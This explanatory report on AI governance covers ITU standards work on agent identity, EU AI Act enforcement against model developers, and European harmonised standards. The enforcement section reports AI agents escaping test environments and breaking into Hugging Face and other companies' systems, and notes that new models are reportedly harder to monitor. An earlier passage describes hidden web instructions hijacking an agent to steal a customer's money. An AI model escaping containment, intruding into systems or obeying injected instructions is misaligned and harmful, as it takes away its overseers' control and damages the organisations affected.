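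A signature cannot prove that a photograph shows a real event, because someone could photograph a fake image on a screen. Websites often delete signatures when users upload pictures, so a missing signature does not show that a file is fake. The best-known format, Content Credentials, comes mainly from an industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, not from the ITU. The ITU can help more by finding gaps between existing standards and getting governments to use compatible ones.

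### AI agents and robots

ITU-T's security group is working on how to identify AI agents and on threats to them. If an agent tries to book a flight, the airline needs to know whom it represents, how much it may spend and whether the customer has withdrawn permission. The ITU has relevant experience because its X.509 standard defines the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A similar certificate could link an agent to the company or person responsible for it.

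In July 2026 the ITU announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI to develop frameworks for agents' digital identity and trustworthy behaviour. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU-T's permanent staff, presented it as a response to the growth of automated traffic, which he puts at more than half of all internet traffic (Onoe, 2026, *AI for Good 2026*). That figure is weak evidence about agents, because automated traffic also includes search engines and simple bots that long predate them.

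Verifying an agent's identity is probably the easier half of the group's task. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agent's certificate remains valid even as it sends the customer's money to the attacker. The certificate helps the airline or bank find the responsible company afterwards, but it does not prevent the theft.

Focus groups prepare ideas and reports but cannot approve Recommendations, so a study group would still have to turn the results into a standard. Another focus group covers embodied AI, which is AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. Its parent group is Study Group 21, the multimedia group that produced F.748.44. Study Group 21 has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, according to ITU, and has written a new standard on embodied AI systems.

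### The AI for Good summit, its commission and the standards database

The ITU has run AI for Good since 2017 to promote uses of AI in areas such as health, education and disaster response. The 2026 summit took place in Geneva from 7 to 10 July, right after the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It shared the week with an older UN forum on digital development, and the events together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. The programme combined discussions on standards with robot demonstrations, start-up competitions and a film festival.

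Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, were the event's top sponsors. ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) lists South Korea's and Japan's ministries for digital technology as sponsors at the next level. The organisers introduced a participation fee but exempted civil society organisations, member states and UN agencies. Sponsors do not gain votes on standards, but organisers who depend on AI companies for money may find it harder to give those companies' critics a prominent place.

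The same concern applies to the new AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the summit. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. None of the three represents civil society. At the first meeting, the commissioners called for action on trust, equal access and practical uses of AI. The commission does not approve Recommendations, so its influence depends on whether governments and companies listen to its members.

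The ITU launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at the 2025 summit with documents from ISO, IEC, the ITU and two engineering bodies, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). By July 2026 it also covered ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, and South Korea's TTA. The ITU counted over 800 standards and technical publications in the database in March.

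A company that wants to test a chatbot can search the database for an existing method before it commissions a new one, and a standards body can check whether another has already started the same work. The database cannot show which of two overlapping documents is better, and both bodies remain free to continue their work.

### What governments decided on AI in Doha

The ITU's mandate on AI rests largely on Resolution 214, which the member states adopted in 2022. The United States and Canada had proposed a version of it, as had European governments. By 2026 the American position had changed. In *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published by CircleID, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski describes an American amendment that would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU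 from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics.

The amendment matched what American officials had told the UN that September. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that President Trump asked other countries to adopt the term "superintelligence" and that his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global regulator. Five other proposals on the resolution came from Australia, China with India and Viet Nam, and regional groups from Africa, Europe and the Arab world. Rutkowski, who opposed the American text, calls these proposals modest.

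The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. Of the ITU's member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's official decisions. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), they agreed that the ITU will promote secure AI systems that work together, support international AI standards, and help developing countries gain the skills to use the technology.

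The announcement still uses the term "AI", which suggests that the proposed renaming failed. It does not mention AI regulation or ethics, so it is unclear whether the ban on such work passed in some form. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users could access them, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted. Most people therefore had to rely on a press announcement to learn what 179 governments had decided.

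The conference also approved strategic and financial plans for 2028 to 2031, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026). In March the ITU's secretariat had asked for more money for AI work, which then consisted of over 100 activities.

### How far the ITU's work on AI should go

The best argument for giving the ITU a large role is that almost every country already belongs to it. A government with no major AI company can still vote on the ITU's priorities and oppose a Recommendation that would harm its interests. The ITU also publishes its finished Recommendations for free, whereas a small company or regulator has to buy most ISO standards. Its training programmes can help a country that has a vote but too few experts to use it well.

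Critics reply that the ITU is a telecommunications agency. Much of its AI work does concern telecommunications, such as standards on using machine learning to manage networks or predict call quality. In 2024 a draft resolution from Australia, Canada and the United States described ITU-T's AI work as "in support of telecommunications/ICT". F.748.44 is harder to fit into that remit, because a model's reasoning ability has little to do with the network that delivers its answers. But the ITU's experience is clearly relevant to identifying agents across networks.

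ITU members have already disagreed about how large a role it should have in governing the internet. At its 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty and 55 did not. Before the Doha meeting, some governments again wanted to reopen that treaty, while the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, opposed new negotiations. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* explains that other organisations already coordinate much of the internet, so a larger ITU role could conflict with theirs. AI standards raise a similar problem because SC 42 and many industry groups are already writing them.

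A second objection is that a few states and large companies can steer the work. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often base their own policies on ITU standards, and the companies also sold surveillance equipment. Human rights lawyers complained that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and suggested ways to use the technology. Specifying which personal features a city's cameras should record affects the people in the street, but they have no place in a study group.

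Chinese companies and a Chinese ministry also proposed the foundation model standards. This is within the rules, since any member may submit a proposal, and American and European companies often choose to work elsewhere. A test of reasoning is also much less worrying than a specification for surveillance cameras. But the fast procedure relies on other members to read drafts and object to problems, which is a weak safeguard when few of them take part.

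The third objection is that many Recommendations go unused. Adoption of the ITU's older standards has varied widely. X.509 certificates protect connections to most websites, and the H.264 video format, which the ITU developed jointly with ISO and IEC, is on almost every phone. X.400, the ITU's standard for electronic mail, lost most of its market to simpler internet email despite government backing. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, but that figure includes drafts and is no guide to how many will be used. Adoption of F.748.44 by companies that had no part in writing it would be better evidence of its value than the ITU's approval.

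## The European Commission: enforcing the AI Act on model developers

The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring it and, in an extreme case, shut the developer out of the European market. Ignoring an ITU Recommendation carries no legal penalty. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not announced a fine.

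### What the AI Act regulates

Most of the AI Act is about uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as using AI to exploit vulnerable people. The bans have included "nudification" apps since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Act also sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the EU has postponed those duties. Chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and deepfakes need a label. The Act places almost no duties on most other software, such as spam filters. Fines for the banned practices reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

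Rules like these suit a product with one purpose much better than a model that can write code, answer medical questions and run a company's customer service. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no chapter on such models. The European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, and they added one. The chapter applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based.

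Every provider has four duties. It must document how it built and tested the model, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the summary lists the main data collections. A newspaper could use it to see whether a developer had trained on a well-known archive of web pages, but probably not whether it had trained on a particular article.

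Some providers have fewer duties or more time to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

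### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as risks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

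The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose a developer trains two models on 15 trillion tokens:

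- With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- With 400 billion parameters, it is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

The provider of the larger model must notify the AI Office without delay. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities justify this.

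Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But a small model trained on a larger model's answers can acquire many of the same abilities with far less compute. Developers can also improve results by letting a model reason for longer, without adding to its training compute. The Commission's power to designate smaller models will therefore matter more as training becomes more efficient.

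A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The detail is in a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers, civil society groups and governments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

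Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. For each model, the developer then identifies the risks, tests for them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The developer sends the AI Office a report with its reasoning and continues to monitor the model after release. It must also give named people responsibility for managing the risks.

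The chapter gives developers two days to submit a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act. But the Act requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough.

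The chapter shares a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001 in that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Under the chapter, though, a regulator reads their reasoning and can challenge it. It is less clear whether the regulator can also check the facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

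Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Act's duties apply to all model developers, whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, but it gives no presumption of conformity. Signing mainly affects how the Commission treats a company. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other providers can expect more frequent and detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

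### An enforcement case, step by step

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros sells a model in the EU, and an agent built on it breaks into a hospital's computers. The AI Office would probably start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue", which it calls its preferred first tool.

If the Office isn't satisfied with the answers, it can send a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The Office might ask for the pre-release safety tests and the agent's activity logs.

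Documents may not show whether the fault is still there. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to the source code, the weights (the numbers that training produced) and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do, which is a sensible precaution because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass the tests.

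The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and the developer may object to an expert who isn't independent. The Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, since few organisations can test frontier models and developers hire many of them.

The Office might also want to interview the engineers. According to Mondaq, the power to do that and to inspect company premises comes from Article 75a, which covers AI systems, not the models inside them. The Office supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, so it could probably interview staff if the agent were the developer's own product. If a different company had built the agent, the Office would have to rely mainly on written questions and its own tests of the model.

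Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to fix the fault or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, such as limits on what its agents may do without approval, and the Commission can make these binding. In an emergency, the Commission can act before completing a full case. If it has provisionally found a breach and there is a risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures that keep the model off the market.

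To fine a developer under Article 101, the Commission must open formal proceedings, send its preliminary findings, give the developer at least 21 days to reply and, on request, let it see the file. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, although steps in an investigation restart this period. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

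The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For this developer, 3% of 20 billion euros is 600 million euros. For a start-up with a turnover of 300 million euros, 3% is 9 million, so its maximum is 15 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros.

The maximum fine is based on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the developer's turnover had since tripled to 60 billion euros, the maximum fine would be 1% of its current turnover.

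Refusing to provide information carries the same maximum fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or 7.5 million euros, but the Act sets that one for misleading national authorities and certification bodies.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May OpenAI offered it access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber. Four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had not produced a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test Mythos, because the American government had restricted the model's release abroad.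 The Commission's new powers may not prevent a repeat, since a developer cannot easily obey a European order for access if American law forbids it to share the model.

Two incidents became public just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

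The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, in which Mätzler draws on his work representing providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine model providers that fail to respond.

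In September the Commission took a harsher tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). A week later Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test.

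The AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to an October Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission does not seem to have opened formal proceedings, although several news outlets called this an investigation. On 9 November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something that could follow.

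Three days earlier, the Commission had sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This is a serious weakness in the reporting system, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

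Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies had answered the August requests by then and that the Commission was analysing the replies. A fine could still be years away. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025.

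### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. One of them is Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act. The Commission rejects their claim. Regnier says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a company's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

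In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a live website is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accidental escape well. Article 55 helps the Commission more, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company could reply that this duty starts only when the model is on the market. If the Commission issues a fine on this basis,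 the EU's courts will probably have to decide which reading is correct.

Signatories of the Code have a weaker claim to the exemption because they have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the promise is voluntary and doesn't help victims claim compensation. The EU has shelved a proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

### Staff and money

Published figures for the AI Office's size differ. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen said in June that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 in October. Many of the staff do work other than enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI.

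The units that matter most for enforcement are the one that handles regulation and compliance and the one that handles the risks of the most advanced models. They employed 71 people in total in the summer, and Politis reports that the Commission expected them to gain about 40 posts during 2027.

The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 111 people, roughly 50 fewer. The real gap is probably larger, because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the Act.

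The Office can buy some expertise, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about 9 million euros for technical help with AI safety. Providers also do much of the work, because they must document their models and answer questions at their own expense. But the Office still needs people who can notice what is missing from a long technical reply. Benifei has called for more technical staff, and for political backing and operational independence so that the Office can act quickly.

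### Who does what

The AI Office shares the work with other bodies, and only some of them can take action against a company.

| Body | Who is in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Supervises providers of general-purpose models, the systems they build on their own models, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines |
| National authorities | Officials in each member state | Enforce the rules for most other AI systems |
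| European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's own privacy regulator | Supervises AI that EU institutions use |
| AI Board | Representatives of the member states | Coordinates national approaches and advises the Commission |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Warns the AI Office of systemic risks and advises on evaluations |
| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and academics | Gives the Commission and the AI Board outside views |

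The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a German company builds recruitment software on the same model, the German authority supervises that software, but it would need the AI Office's help to get information from OpenAI if it traced a fault to the model. The German company can also complain to the Office directly.

This arrangement depends on national governments as well as the Commission, which says that effective enforcement requires member states to appoint their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

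The scientific panel's members serve for two years, and no country may have more than three members. In October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, AI that improves itself and the monitoring of models, according to the European Commission.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow the rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy them. The EU's data protection law has spread in both ways.

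There are good reasons to expect some of this with AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If it satisfies the AI Office by teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, users in Brazil will probably get the same refusals. Most of the leading American developers have also signed the Code.

But many of the Act's benefits may not extend beyond the EU. A developer's safety report goes to the AI Office, not to a regulator in Brazil. A recall would remove a model only from the European market, and a developer can avoid the rules by not selling there. Meta kept image-capable models out of Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

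The evidence that governments copy the Act is mixed. South Korea's framework act has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk uses, but Colorado has repealed its law on high-risk AI. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, much as the Code does. But its drafters relied on a report commissioned by California's governor, and large AI companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, to publish such frameworks. The Code and the California law may therefore be similar because both built on what companies were already doing.

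The United States is the biggest obstacle. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. President Trump firmly opposes regulating AI, and billions of dollars in EU fines on American technology companies have already angered Washington. The Act imposes the same duties on developers of any nationality, including the French company Mistral, but American critics can point out that its rules on frontier AI apply mainly to American companies, because most frontier developers are American.

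These objections may weaken enforcement inside Europe too. An EU official told AFP (in a report carried by The New Indian Express) that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. If the Commission is reluctant to fine developers under its own law, other governments have less reason to copy that law.

European leaders are now pursuing an international agreement. They hope Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make one easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate such an agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. An agreement would be less urgent if other countries were already adopting the EU's rules.

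## CEN and CENELEC: the European standards behind the AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Its duties on human oversight, data and risk management are just as broad. The EU has written many of its product laws this way since 1985, setting goals in the law and leaving most of the technical detail to private standards bodies.

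For AI, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members include national bodies from a few countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other subjects. They set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In July 2026 the committee had 18 published documents and 35 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

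### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the subjects it wants covered and sets a deadline. It issued the first request on AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A second request later brought the work into line with the final law. Both requests concern high-risk systems, so JTC 21's standards won't cover how frontier developers should test their models; for now, the Code of Practice covers that.

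Working groups in JTC 21 write the drafts. A finished draft goes to the national bodies for the Enquiry, in which they vote and send comments. It then normally goes to a second ballot, the Formal Vote. Larger countries' votes carry more weight, whereas ISO gives each national body one vote. The national bodies must then adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, which ISO does not require.

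The European Commission decides whether a finished standard has any legal effect. Its staff attend JTC 21 as observers, and according to its *General FAQ*, it reviews the substance of each one. If the text accurately reflects the Act, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

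Companies may still comply in other ways, but they then have to convince the authorities without the presumption of conformity. A company that sells biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must pay an outside body to do so.

### One duty, worked through

Article 17 of the Act will require the company with the recruitment software to have a quality management system. It lists 13 elements that the company must put in writing, including how it tests the product, manages data, reports serious incidents and monitors the software after sale, but does not explain how to do any of them.

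EN 18286, the first of the new standards, gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). In ordinary quality management, a good product is mainly one that meets customers' requirements, but Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance. For example, an employer might be happy with software that rejects parents returning to work, but the software could still break the law.

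To monitor the software after sale, the company could write a procedure under which a named employee compares shortlisting rates every month. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of applicants without a gap in employment and 21% of equally qualified applicants with one, so that the second rate is 70% of the first. If the procedure treats anything below 90% as a fault, an engineer must find the cause, a colleague must approve the correction, and a manager must decide whether to warn customers. After the correction, the rates are 30% and 28%, a ratio of 93%, and the company files the results. An authority that inspects the company in 2028 would presume that its quality management system meets Article 17, provided the company has also followed the rest of the standard.

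The company chose the 90% itself. The Act requires providers to test against thresholds they have set in advance, but it doesn't say what those thresholds should be, and a standard for every sector can hardly specify them. The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001, that companies set their own limits, therefore applies partly to the European standards. But Article 9 requires the company to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through the product's design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable, so an authority could decide that 90% is too low.

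A presumption of conformity with Article 17 does not cover Article 9, which has its own standard on risk management, prEN 18228. That standard is still a draft (the "pr" marks a proposed standard). Until the Commission cites it, the company has to show for itself that it has properly managed the risk to applicants.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for Article 17 instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, mainly because the two serve different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 had been the obvious candidate because it already existed and large companies held certificates for it.

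ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, wrote in a 2024 brief that the European standards should deal with risks to people and cover the AI system as well as the organisation behind it.

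Suppose the recruitment company estimates a 1% chance of a lawsuit over employment gaps, at a cost of 500,000 euros. Its expected loss is 5,000 euros. If retraining the model costs 50,000 euros, a company that considers only its own interests would not fix the fault. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to assess the effect on applicants too, but the company could record that effect and still accept the risk under its own criteria. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts no matter how little it costs the company.

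A company can leave some of its products out of the scope of an ISO certificate, but the Act's duties apply to every high-risk system it sells.

Under WTO rules, standards bodies should build on international standards, but they may depart from one that gives too little protection. The EU essentially argues that this exception applies here. Critics can object that separate European standards make companies run two systems and undermine the purpose of international standards. Companies duplicate less work than this suggests, because one certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has internal audits, named responsibilities and a risk register, and can add what the Act requires.

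### How the standards fell behind the law

In its first request, the European Commission set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for the standards. That would have left companies 15 months before the main high-risk duties took effect on 2 August 2026. JTC 21 missed the deadline, and by then its leaders expected the work to run into 2026.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by letting a draft that passed the Enquiry skip the Formal Vote and having a small group finish the most delayed drafts. They called the measures exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern was reasonable, because when a draft skips the Formal Vote, the drafters deal with the Enquiry comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s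 Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company could build its procedures around a text with known faults and have to change them soon afterwards.

EN 18286 does not seem to have used the shortcut. It went to Enquiry on 30 October 2025, and CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by 30 July. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Nearly 41 months had passed since the first request, and the other main standards were still unfinished.

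The EU had already changed the law by then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would start the high-risk duties after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on fixed final dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states kept the final dates but removed the condition about standards and support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made these changes and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

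| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates reduce the influence of the people who write the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, a slow committee could have delayed the law until the final dates. Now the duties start whether or not the standards exist, although the EU could postpone them again. But companies may have to comply without the standards meant to help them.

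The delay will also have a lasting effect. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to each type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore probably keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even if they don't change.

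### What is ready and what happens if the rest is late

The stages below come from catalogue entries and Portail Qualité's July list. EN 18286 appears to be the only one of these standards that had been cited by early December 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry draft issued May 2026 |
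| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

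EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the Enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around May 2027, and companies will have about seven months to apply it before the December deadline. At that pace, a draft that enters the Enquiry after the end of 2026 would miss the deadline. Skipping the Formal Vote could save some months, but the Commission's review would still take time.

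The Commission can write common specifications under Article 41 if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also have no reason to expect a suitable standard to be cited in the EU's Official Journal within a reasonable time. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity.

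Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission has used them for medical products, including HIV tests, but as of early December it does not seem to have done so for AI.

One advantage of common specifications is that the Commission, unlike a standards committee, answers to Parliament. Another is that the text would be free to read in the Official Journal. But the Commission would need engineers to write it, and the AI Office is already short of technical staff. The threat of common specifications may be more useful than the specifications themselves, because it gives companies in JTC 21 a reason to finish their standards.

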